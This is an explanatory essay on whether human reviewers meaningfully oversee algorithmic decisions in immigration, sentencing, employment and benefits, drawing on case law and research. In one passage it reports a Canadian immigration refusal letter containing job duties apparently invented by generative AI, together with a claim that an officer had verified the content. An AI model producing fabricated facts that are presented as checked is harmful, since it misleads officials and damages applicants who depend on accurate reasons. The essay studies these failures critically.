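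The traders' lawyers later questioned the Secretary in court about how much of the record he had studied and whom he had consulted. In 1941 the Court ruled that this questioning should not have been allowed. Judges cannot be cross-examined about how they reached a judgment, and the Court thought officials deserved the same respect. American courts have since allowed such questioning mainly where there is strong evidence of bad faith, so although the official must really make the decision, the person affected can rarely question them about whether they did.

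Courts presume that officials have read the file partly for practical reasons. Otherwise, every refusal would have to list and discuss each document, and every disappointed applicant could call the official as a witness. The presumption is also probably right about most officials in ordinary conditions. The experiments on automation bias give us reason to doubt it when an official has six minutes per file and a recommendation on the screen. But a claimant usually needs the authority's logs to show what conditions the official worked in.

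### Canada's Chinook cases

Canadian judges have considered these problems more often than most, because the immigration department, IRCC, has used a tool called Chinook since 2018. According to IRCC's *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2024), Chinook is based on Microsoft Excel, displays information from the department's main case system and does not use AI. One part arranges applicants' details in columns, and another offers officers ready-made reasons for refusal, which they can adapt.

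The leading case is the Federal Court of Canada's *Haghshenas v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023). An officer refused Majid Haghshenas, an Iranian, a work permit to start a business installing lifts, and he argued that the decision was based on AI. Justice Brown accepted that AI had assembled some of the input, although IRCC does not describe Chinook that way. He found on the evidence that a visa officer had made the decision. The test was whether the decision was reasonable, "whether or not artificial intelligence was used", and he wrote that holding otherwise would "elevate process over substance".

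The officer's notes were consistent with that finding. They included objections that the business plan would pay an engineer less than the provincial average and that it left out the cost of a warehouse. In March 2022, when the officer refused the permit, writing those objections probably required someone to read the plan.

The Federal Court of Canada examined Chinook much more closely in *Mehrara v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2024). Fatemah Mehrara had run a production workshop in Iran until the pandemic stopped its work, and she wanted to study management in Canada before starting again. The officer refused her a study permit, asking why someone would study while "having to maintain a business" at home, although her application had explained that the company had halted operations.

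Mehrara argued that Chinook had fettered the officer's discretion. Her lawyers estimated that the officer had little time for the file. They also pointed out that the officer's sworn statement resembled another officer's and that the officer had not produced Chinook's user manuals. Justice Battista called these concerns speculative because the time estimate rested on untested assumptions and lawyers might have drafted both statements. He also refused to exempt cases processed with Chinook from the presumption that officers consider all the evidence.

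The judge found no sufficient connection to Chinook but did not need one to rule for Mehrara, because the officer's reasons did not address what she had written. The officer's mistake could have come from a column reading "self-employed" or from a hurried look at the full application.

Later applicants who challenged the tool itself have also failed. Mondaq's *How to Challenge a Legal Decision Made With AI* describes a woman who inferred that software had made the decision because her refusal came quickly and her relatives received similar reasons. The court replied that the family had relied on the same documents, so different reasons would have been more worrying. In *Pjetracaj*, decided in January 2025, the judge required "clear evidence" that the use of Chinook had made a decision unfair or unreasonable. *The Federal Court's dismissal of repetitive challenges to C-11 work permit refusals*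 (Yazdani, 2026) summarises a January 2026 case about entrepreneurs' work permits, in which the court also rejected a claim of "mass refusal".

*Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) concludes from its survey that an applicant must connect the tool to a concrete error. *AI and accountability* (Karas, 2026) adds that applicants often can't get the information they need to do so.

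### Records that nobody kept

Mehrara's lawyers wanted to see the officer's working notes, any risk indicators and the Chinook spreadsheet. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) deletes this material every day. The lawyers did not request an order for its production because it no longer existed. Justice Battista thought they should have requested the order anyway and then argued about what the material's absence meant.

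He then decided that none of the material was relevant to the case. He compared working notes to sticky notes, and said an official's thoughts along the way were "only marginally relevant, if relevant at all" to whether the final reasons were sound. This is almost the reverse of *Pintarich*, where the official's thoughts outweighed the letter. The legal commentary *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, from Administrative Law Matters, sums up how much Mehrara was entitled to know about the tool as "not much at all".

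The judge did warn that the daily deletion "may not reflect best practice", particularly where a file contains risk indicators. These come from another IRCC tool, which searches past applications for patterns associated with fraud or other problems and checks new applications for the same patterns. An investigating officer is supposed to check any match before the deciding officer hears about it. Mehrara's file had no risk indicators, and the officer testified that she did not know what they were.

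The Chinook cases therefore settle less about machine learning than a reader might expect from how many there are. According to IRCC's *Question Period Note*, separate analytics models have helped sort visitor-visa applications since 2018 and automatically approve part of some simple ones, but only officers can refuse an application. A model could still influence an officer's refusal by putting the application in the pile for closer inspection. To show this, an applicant would need to know which pile the file was in and what the officer saw. In its passenger-data judgment, by contrast, the EU's Court of Justice required police units to document both the processing and the officer's review.

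### What reasons, templates and timing can show

Canadian applicants seem to do best when they compare the official's reasons with the file. In the Federal Court of Canada's *Taghizadeh v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2025), an officer had refused a study permit partly because the applicant "does not have significant family ties outside Canada". Farhad Taghizadeh, who was unmarried, had listed his parents and two sisters, all living in his home city in Iran. Justice Gascon set the refusal aside because the officer could not reasonably have written that after truly engaging with the evidence.

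Two months later, in *Dhaliwal v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2025), the Federal Court of Canada considered the same stock sentence and upheld the refusal. Manmohan Singh Dhaliwal had relatives in India but had not mentioned them in his application. Justice Grant called the reasons "brief and rather boilerplate", but found nothing in the file that they failed to address.

A template sentence therefore proves very little by itself. Many applicants do lack family ties, and an officer who has checked may use the standard wording. If the sentence contradicts the file, we can infer that the officer missed or ignored something, but not whether software caused the mistake. When the sentence is true, as in Dhaliwal's case, the judge can't tell whether the officer was careful or pasted it in without reading it.

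Lawyers can learn more by pooling cases. Suppose a law firm has 40 clients whose refusals contain the same sentence, and the sentence is plainly false in nine of them. This is good evidence that officers often insert it without checking. That evidence would help the other 31 clients much less, because the sentence may be true of them.

Timing can be stronger evidence, but only if the figures are reliable, such as those in an authority's own logs. An outsider usually has to divide an office's estimated working hours by its estimated number of cases, as Mehrara's lawyers did in effect. Even a correct average would not show how long the officer spent on her file. The patients suing Cigna had better evidence to start with, because journalists had obtained the company's internal documents.

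An authority can't easily repair bad reasons later. *Federal Court remits case* (Carolino, 2026) reports that the court refused to let the government's lawyer fill gaps in an officer's reasons for rejecting an application from a Nepali student. But the usual remedy is only reconsideration by another officer, who may use the same tool and may refuse the application again with better reasons.

### When software can write the reasons

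Specific reasons used to be decent evidence that a person had read the file, because they were hard to write without reading it. A language model can now produce a paragraph about warehouse costs and engineers' salaries in seconds, so a judge who infers from such detail that an officer did the work may be wrong. The inference will get weaker as more departments use these models.

Canada's immigration department (IRCC) refused an application from Kémy Adé, a researcher with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing, saying that her duties did not match the work experience she claimed. The duties listed in the refusal letter included wiring control circuits and building robot panels, which she had never done or claimed to do (Jamaica Gleaner, 2026). The letter contained a notice that the department had used generative AI. According to Slashdot's *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based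 On AI-Invented Job Duties*, which quotes the *Toronto Star*, the notice also stated that an officer had verified all generated content and that AI had not made or recommended the decision.

The duties may have come from a language model or from another applicant's file. Either way, an officer who compared the letter with her application would have noticed the error. It is strong evidence against the claim of verification in her case, and she could point it out without seeing any logs. If the model had invented something more plausible, such as a slightly different laboratory job, a judge would have found the mistake harder to recognise.

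Judges can act on a faulty passage without finding out whether AI wrote it. In *Horvath*, decided in November 2026, a tribunal had removed a man's refugee status partly because of a quotation from a Federal Court judgment. The court could not find the judgment, and it sent the case back because the invented quotation answered the main legal question (Mach, 2026, *Adjudicator relied on 'phantom' citation to remove refugee status*). Nobody argued that AI was involved. The man's lawyer suspected carelessness, and the tribunal said it tells its members not to use AI for decisions.

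### Tameside and the duty to inquire

British law also allows a challenge based on what the authority knew about the tool. This approach comes from a dispute in Tameside, near Manchester, where the council had agreed to replace its selective grammar schools. After an election in 1976, a new council decided to keep them, which meant choosing pupils within a few months while teachers threatened not to cooperate. The education minister thought this unreasonable and ordered the council to carry out the original plan.

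The House of Lords ruled against the minister. Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could select pupils reasonably well without the teachers.

In *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (2026), Samiul Huq argues that the Tameside duty applies to officials who rely on AI. The safeguards that British data-protection law has required since February 2026 don't cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even if AI strongly influenced them, but the Tameside duty doesn't depend on whether a human was meaningfully involved. Where AI materially influences a decision, Huq thinks the authority should investigate the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case, and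 should find out more about the system the more it relies on it.

The duty would suit the benefits office, where 600 of 1,000 flags are wrong. A caseworker can't discover this error rate from one claimant's file, but the authority can estimate it by checking a sample of flags. If the authority cut benefits mainly because of the flags and had never tried to learn how often they were wrong, a claimant could argue that it lacked the most basic information it needed.

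However, courts apply a demanding test, which comes partly from a 2014 case about where to rebury King Richard III. The High Court held that the authority itself primarily decides what to investigate. A judge will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information, not merely because further inquiries would have been sensible. If the benefits office had only read a supplier's test report from another city, it might well win, even though a local test would have been much better.

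The legal scholar Paul Craig questions whether this standard is strict enough for AI and suggests closer scrutiny where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq replies that the existing standard can adapt, because information about a system's reliability becomes central once an authority depends heavily on it. Huq's reply works for an authority that made no inquiries, but Craig's worry seems justified for an authority that made a few weak ones.

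The Court of Appeal has already required a similar inquiry under a different rule. In *Bridges* (2020), South Wales Police had used facial recognition in public places without trying to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The supplier would not disclose its training data. The court held that the force had breached its statutory duty to consider equality. The police argued that an officer checked every match, but the court did not accept this as a substitute for investigating the software, noting that people also make mistakes when identifying faces. The case supports Huq's argument but doesn't prove that judges will extend the *Tameside* rule, because the equality duty is more specific.

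### Loomis and the sentencing score

In the United States, people have challenged scores mainly under the constitutional right to due process, which requires fair procedures before the state takes away someone's liberty or property. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. Prosecutors also linked him to a drive-by shooting, but he denied involvement. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rated him a high risk of reoffending. The judge mentioned the scores when sentencing him to six years in prison.

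In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued that he could not check the scores' accuracy because the company kept its method secret, and that a score based on group data denied him an individualized sentence. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected both arguments because Loomis could check the answers and public records that went into the tool, and the judge had other grounds for the sentence. The judge had also said after sentencing that he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores.

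That last point is weak evidence, because few judges would admit that a secret score had decided a sentence, and Loomis had no way to test the claim. It may well be true, since the Dane County bail judge in the earlier trial often agreed with a formula without seeing its recommendation. Checking the inputs also didn't tell Loomis how the tool weighed them.

The court did limit how judges may use the scores. A score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and the judge must explain what else supports the sentence. Reports with COMPAS scores must also include warnings to judges, including that the method is secret, that the scores describe groups, and that some studies raise questions about how the tool classifies minority offenders.

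The duty to explain is more useful than the warning because an appeal court can examine the explanation, while a warning made little difference in the European hiring and lending experiment. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote separately that the court had struggled to understand how COMPAS worked. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

### The Houston teachers

Teachers in Houston had more success with a similar argument about secrecy. Their school district rated them with software that compared pupils' test scores with the scores predicted from earlier tests, and it used low ratings as a ground for ending contracts. The company that calculated the ratings treated its method as a trade secret, and the district did not check the ratings.

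In May 2017, a federal court in Texas let the teachers' due-process claim go to trial. Teachers had a protected interest in their jobs but no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct. The scores depended on one another, so an error in one teacher's score could affect many others. The district had told teachers that it could not simply correct a single score, because that would require rerunning the whole analysis. The judge dismissed the teachers' other constitutional claims, including one that the ratings were irrational.

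The company did not have to publish its method, but the judge reasoned that a public body should stop using a secret formula if it can't give people a fair hearing while relying on it. The district settled in October 2017, before trial, and agreed not to use such scores to dismiss teachers who could not verify them.

Even a Houston manager who considered a dismissal at length could not have told whether the score was right, so nobody needed to prove that the managers had failed to think. The district also had less to go on than the sentencing judge in *Loomis*, who had a criminal record and a hearing. The two rulings are compatible, but neither settles cases in which officials have some other evidence and still give most weight to a score that nobody can check.

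### The European Court of Human Rights

The European Court of Human Rights does not yet seem to have ruled on whether an official who follows a machine output has really made the decision. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), police had apparently used facial recognition to find a peaceful protester. The Court decided the case on privacy and free expression grounds and did not examine how much an officer had relied on the match.

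In *Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023), Turkish courts had convicted a teacher of belonging to a terrorist organisation, mainly because intelligence data showed that he had used an encrypted messaging app called ByLock. Human judges heard the case and signed the verdict, but the European Court of Human Rights found that they had treated use of the app as almost automatic proof of guilt, without properly establishing what he knew and intended. This violated the rule against punishment without law. The trial was also unfair, partly because he had no real chance to challenge the data. The Turkish courts had not shown him the raw data or submitted it to an independent expert, as he had requested.

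The list of ByLock users was not a machine-learned prediction, and the rule against punishment without law applies only to criminal offences. That part of the judgment therefore does not cover a benefits office that merely stops a payment. It would apply if a prosecutor took the office's fraud score to court and the judges accepted the score in place of proof that the claimant had meant to deceive anyone.

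## Decide whether human review is the right safeguard

The earlier checks may show that a review does not work and that the organisation cannot easily fix it. The benefits office, whose reviewers catch about 10 per cent of wrong flags, could hire more reviewers, strengthen appeals and let the software decide, return the decisions to caseworkers alone, or drop the model. The best choice depends partly on the reasons for having a reviewer.

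### Green's case against relying on reviewers

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2021) reviews 41 laws, guidelines, manuals and rulings on how people should oversee government algorithms. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise officials' discretion, and seven call for meaningful human input. Most research suggests that people can't reliably do what these policies require, so Green argues that all three approaches fail. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, but they then rely on the same staff to catch its errors.

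Green also argues that these policies make bad systems easier to adopt, because an agency can answer every complaint about errors by pointing to the official who may override the system. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin court allowed judges to use a risk score as long as it did not determine the sentence. Green points out that a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and then it has to be good enough to do so. The court relied on the judges' discretion and so avoided deciding whether this score was good enough.

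Software suppliers can offer the same reassurance with the phrase "human in the loop". *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) compares the phrase to the environmental claims companies make to look greener than they are. A buyer can't tell from the phrase what the person sees or can change.

The claim that people can't oversee algorithms is somewhat too strong. Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County were less likely to follow scores that were wrong because of a fault, and the Dane County bail judge did better than the formula. But Green's argument about legitimacy would hold even if reviewers were excellent. If a reviewer corrected every false match in a police face-recognition system, the police would still be watching people they had no good reason to watch.

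### Evidence and approval before adoption

Under Green's alternative, a public agency would have to justify an algorithm in writing before using it in high-stakes decisions. Some uses would be prohibited however accurate the algorithm was. Whether other uses were allowed would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how far the agency can trust the algorithm, given what is at stake.

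| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| Trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides, mostly or entirely | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit |

An agency that wants people to work with the algorithm would also have to show that they can do so. It would run experiments with lay people first, because these are quick and cheap, and then with the staff who would use the algorithm. The public or an elected body would then review the agency's justification. Green's model for this review is the process in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have needed the council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018.

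The proposal's great advantage is that the benefits office would have had to run its hidden test before it cut anyone's payments, and a catch rate of 10 per cent would presumably have ended the project. However, a council may approve a system that mistreats people voters dislike, and benefit claimants are seldom popular, so its approval can't replace individual rights.

The proposal also treats people and machines unequally. When the evidence is missing, Green would have people decide alone by default, although nobody has to prove that they decide well. Green replies that officials already work under many constraints, which is true but doesn't show that their decisions are accurate.

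### Huq's right to a well-calibrated machine decision

Aziz Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, shares many of Green's doubts about reviewers. Unlike Green, he would give people a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead of a human one where a machine is suited to the decision. (He is not the Samiul Huq who wrote about the Tameside duty.)

Huq cites American sentencing as an example. Until 2005, federal judges had to follow guidelines that worked much like a simple algorithm. After the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory, sentences for similar offenders differed more from judge to judge, and some studies found that racial disparities grew. Huq also cites studies in which probation officers' overrides made predictions of reoffending less accurate.

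An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, and she was refused federal housing assistance until a conscientious official looked into it. Her case seems to support human review, but Huq answers that we must consider everyone who would use the same appeal. Some people whom the system rightly refused would also persuade a reviewer, perhaps at the expense of someone in greater need. If the system lacks a relevant fact, Huq would rather add it for everyone than only for those who appeal.

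Statisticians call a score calibrated if it matches how often the predicted result occurs. The welfare agency's 30 per cent scores were calibrated, but using them could still lead the agency to flag 700 people with correct claims. Huq's standard is broader than calibration, though still unfinished. Under it, the tool must not rely on flawed training data, must meet the industry's usual standards of performance, and should respect due process, privacy and equality.

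Huq would not use machines for decisions that have too little data, no sound measure of the result, or an ethical element. This leaves many decisions to people, including whether a parent is fit to keep a child. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) endorses the general idea that people should get the better decision, whether it comes from a person or a machine.

### Where a reviewer is likely to improve accuracy

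Michigan's unemployment agency is a difficult case for Huq. Between 2013 and 2015 its MiDAS system labelled 40,195 claims as fraudulent, about 85 per cent of them wrongly. According to Huq's later essay in Psyche, *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, about 44 per cent of fraud findings were wrong when staff worked with the system. Huq considers this not much better than flipping a coin, but it is still much better than 85 per cent. The staff may have had easier claims, which could explain some of the difference, but these figures don't suggest that they made things worse.

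Vaccaro and colleagues' review of more than a hundred studies helps explain the conflicting results. According to Wilson and colleagues' summary, people and AI together performed worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them reduced performance where the AI was better than the person and improved it where the AI was not. Reviewers therefore seem most likely to improve accuracy when the system is weak, which is also when there is most reason not to use it.

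An organisation can test whether human review reduces serious mistakes by having the model alone, reviewers alone, and reviewers with the model decide the same closed cases. If the model alone makes the fewest serious mistakes, the organisation can't justify human review as a way to catch errors, though it may have other reasons to keep it.

### Reasons that do not depend on accuracy

*Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* (Binns, 2022) defends individual justice, the idea that each case deserves to be assessed on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. Binns argues that only human judgement can meaningfully provide this. For example, a benefits rule might stop payments for three months when someone leaves a job "without good reason". If a man quits because his manager told him to falsify safety records, a caseworker can consider whether the rule was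 meant for someone like him, even if no past case resembles his.

Huq replies that people generalise too, and that software can take account of many facts about an individual. Also, if the law makes only a fixed list of facts relevant, a new reason can't change the answer. This is a good reply when the rule is an income limit of €1,200 a month, but not when the rule contains a phrase like "without good reason". Individual justice is therefore a strong argument for human judgement where the law leaves room for it.

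Binns acknowledges that individual justice must coexist with consistency and non-discrimination, and that organisations may apply human judgement unevenly. If caseworkers look closely only at cases that arrive with a lawyer's letter, the man who quit needs a lawyer to get individual justice. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) suggests a fairer way to decide who gets this attention, based on how individualised and uncertain a data-driven rule is and how much harm it can do.

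Dignity is harder to define. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) object to the argument that human decisions are so flawed that machines must be an improvement. They argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. Huq distrusts the word "dignity", which one survey found had five meanings in US Supreme Court opinions. Huq also suggests that software may spare welfare applicants some of the stigma of facing an official. Both views may be right about the same claimant, who might prefer to apply online but would want to talk to someone before losing her home.

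Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue in *The Right to Contest AI* that individuals should be able to contest AI decisions, in addition to regulation of whole systems. Huq accepts that many criminal-justice and welfare decisions entitle people to some hearing, but doubts that a person has to conduct it. Hearings also cost money and can add errors. But Huq concedes having no complete answer to those who believe the state's authority over people depends on letting them take part.

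Experiments can't settle this disagreement. If hearings for 1,000 claimants led to ten more wrong decisions than the model would make alone, a legislature could reasonably decide that hearing people justifies those errors, or that it doesn't. But if it keeps the hearings, it should not defend them as a way to reduce errors.

### Who answers and who gets the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how someone can be held responsible for a result they had little control over. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest operator in an automated system may take the blame and so protect the technology.

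*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) gives the example of the USS John McCain, an American destroyer that collided with another ship in 2017, killing ten sailors. Its new navigation system was prone to errors, so the captain used it in manual mode, not knowing that this removed safeguards. The display showed which station was steering, but the type was so small that neither helmsman noticed the wrong station had control. The Navy charged the captain with homicide and later committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same system.

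Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false face-recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Because the chief and the suppliers chose to use the system, Green holds them more responsible than the officers.

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) concludes that human review often fails for reasons outside the reviewer's control, and urges lawmakers to avoid unproductive "scapegoating". Green would not excuse reviewers completely, but would consider whether anyone could reasonably have expected them to do the job.

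The benefits office could apply this by writing down who is responsible for what before it uses the model. A reviewer would be responsible for ignoring a bank statement they had time to read. The manager who allowed 6 minutes for a 45-minute job would be responsible for the statements nobody opened, and the supplier would be responsible for a fault it had concealed. The office should also name a senior official who can suspend the model, since a clerk who can change only one result has no control over the other 999.

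### Decide what the person is there to do

Crootof and colleagues find that policymakers rarely say what they want the person to do. The researchers identify nine possible roles, which can overlap. The right-hand column lists the evidence an organisation might look for in each case.

| Role | What the person does | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fixes factual errors, results that don't fit the circumstances, and bias | Catch rate and wrongful-override rate, also by group |
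| Resilience | Takes over or stops the system in an emergency | Drills in which staff do so in time |
| Justificatory | Gives reasons | Reasons that match the file and that the claimant can contest |
| Dignitary | Protects the dignity of the person affected | Claimants' accounts of how staff treated them |
| Accountability | Accepts liability or censure | Real control over what went wrong |
| Stand-in | Shows that someone has acted, or represents other people and their values | A stated purpose beyond appearances |
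| Friction | Slows decisions down | Time for people to object before harm occurs |
| "Warm body" | Keeps a job | The job still exists |
| Interface | Helps people deal with the system | Users who understand what to do next |

Only the corrective role, and to some extent the resilience role, depends directly on improving the system's results. A failed hidden test is therefore a strong reason to stop relying on someone to correct errors, but not to dismiss the employee who explains decisions by phone.

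### Why relying on complaints protects few people

Review on request can save staff time because staff review only the cases of people who object, but it can't correct errors that nobody complains about. The share of wrong decisions it corrects is at most the proportion of wrongly treated people who ask for a review, multiplied by the proportion of their requests that succeed.

If 10 per cent of the 600 people whom the benefits office wrongly flags each month complained, and reviewers corrected 80 per cent of their cases, 48 people would get their money back and 552 would not. Even if reviewers corrected every case they saw, they would help only the 60 people who complained. Both percentages are invented, but Cigna expected only 5 per cent of patients to appeal against its automated denials.

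People may not complain because they don't know that software made the decision, can't understand the letter, or fear trouble with the office. Huq adds that families with more money and knowledge are more likely to appeal. Imagine that 300 of the 600 wrongly flagged people read the office's language easily and 300 don't. If 20 per cent of the first group and 5 per cent of the second appeal, and all of them win, 240 people in the first group and 285 in the second still lose money. This gap comes from the difference in appeal rates, since the model wrongly flagged the same number of people in each group.

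Managers can also assume that people who don't complain are satisfied, especially if errors bring in money. Michigan's agency could impose large fines for fraud, and its revenue rose from $3 million to $69 million under MiDAS. Huq therefore prefers compulsory audits or an ombudsman (an independent official who investigates complaints and practices) to individual lawsuits.

But an appeal can lead to a wider correction if the organisation looks for the cause of the error. Suppose one claimant proves that the office flagged her because her wage data arrived a month late. The office can then search for everyone with the same delay and correct perhaps 200 cases, including those of people who never appealed. Using appeals in this way seems a better answer to Huq's objection than abolishing them, and Huq accepts that individual appeals may help to diagnose problems in the system.

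### Choose by severity of harm

The severity of a wrong decision depends on what the person loses, how soon the organisation can put it right, and whether money can repair the damage.

| Option | Where it fits best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full human decision, with no machine score | Liberty, custody of a child or loss of a home, especially where the law calls for judgement | People can be slow, inconsistent and biased |
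| Human review of every adverse case before it takes effect | Serious loss, such as an entire benefit or a job | Fails if reviewers lack time or defer to the machine |
| Review on request, with random sampling of the rest | Moderate loss that the organisation can quickly reverse | Leaves most errors outside the sample if few people complain |
| Automation with strong appeal rights | Small, reversible loss under a clear rule, with few errors | Protects only people who appeal |
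| Not using the system | Any severity, if the use is unjust or nobody can test or contest the output | Gives up whatever the system did well |

The strongest argument for leaving a decision entirely to a human is that the decision-maker has no score to defer to. A fully human decision still needs good procedures of its own, as the American sentencing figures suggest.

Reviewing every adverse case protects people who wouldn't complain, but only if reviewers pass the tests in the earlier sections and payments continue until a reviewer has approved the cut.

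Sampling can supplement review on request, as long as the organisation reopens the wrong decisions it finds and has a rule for when to suspend the system.

An appeal against an automated decision is strong if it is free, puts the decision on hold, and goes to someone independent who can award compensation. The organisation can also limit the software in advance, for instance by barring it from reducing any payment by more than €20. Such limits, which Baum and Laux call "anticipatory" oversight, may protect people better than a reviewer who sees thousands of results a day.

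An organisation that drops the system could still make other improvements, such as simplifying a confusing form or using the same data to find people who are missing out on a benefit. Alternatively, it may be able to keep the model and reduce the harm a flag can do. If a flag led only to a letter asking for a wage slip, 600 wrong flags would still waste people's time, but nobody would lose money unless the office treated a failure to reply as proof of guilt.

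The law may rule out some of these choices. In the EU, an organisation needs an exception under Article 22 of the GDPR to make decisions without human reviewers, and a delivery platform is not allowed to close a courier's account without them. The UK now allows most automated decisions if safeguards are in place.

For the benefits office, no appeal procedure could make up for a model that is wrong in 600 of 1,000 flags. If the office repaired the model so that only 30 of 300 monthly flags were wrong, it could combine several options. Suppose 30 of the 300 flags would stop someone's entire benefit. Reviewing these in full would take 22.5 of the office's 100 hours. The other 270 people would get a letter and three weeks to object before a small reduction. If 40 objected, their reviews would take another 30 hours. The office should use the remaining 47.5 hours to review 63 people, chosen at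 random from the 230 who had not replied, before it reduces their payments. It should decide beforehand how many errors among those 63 would make it suspend the reductions for everyone.
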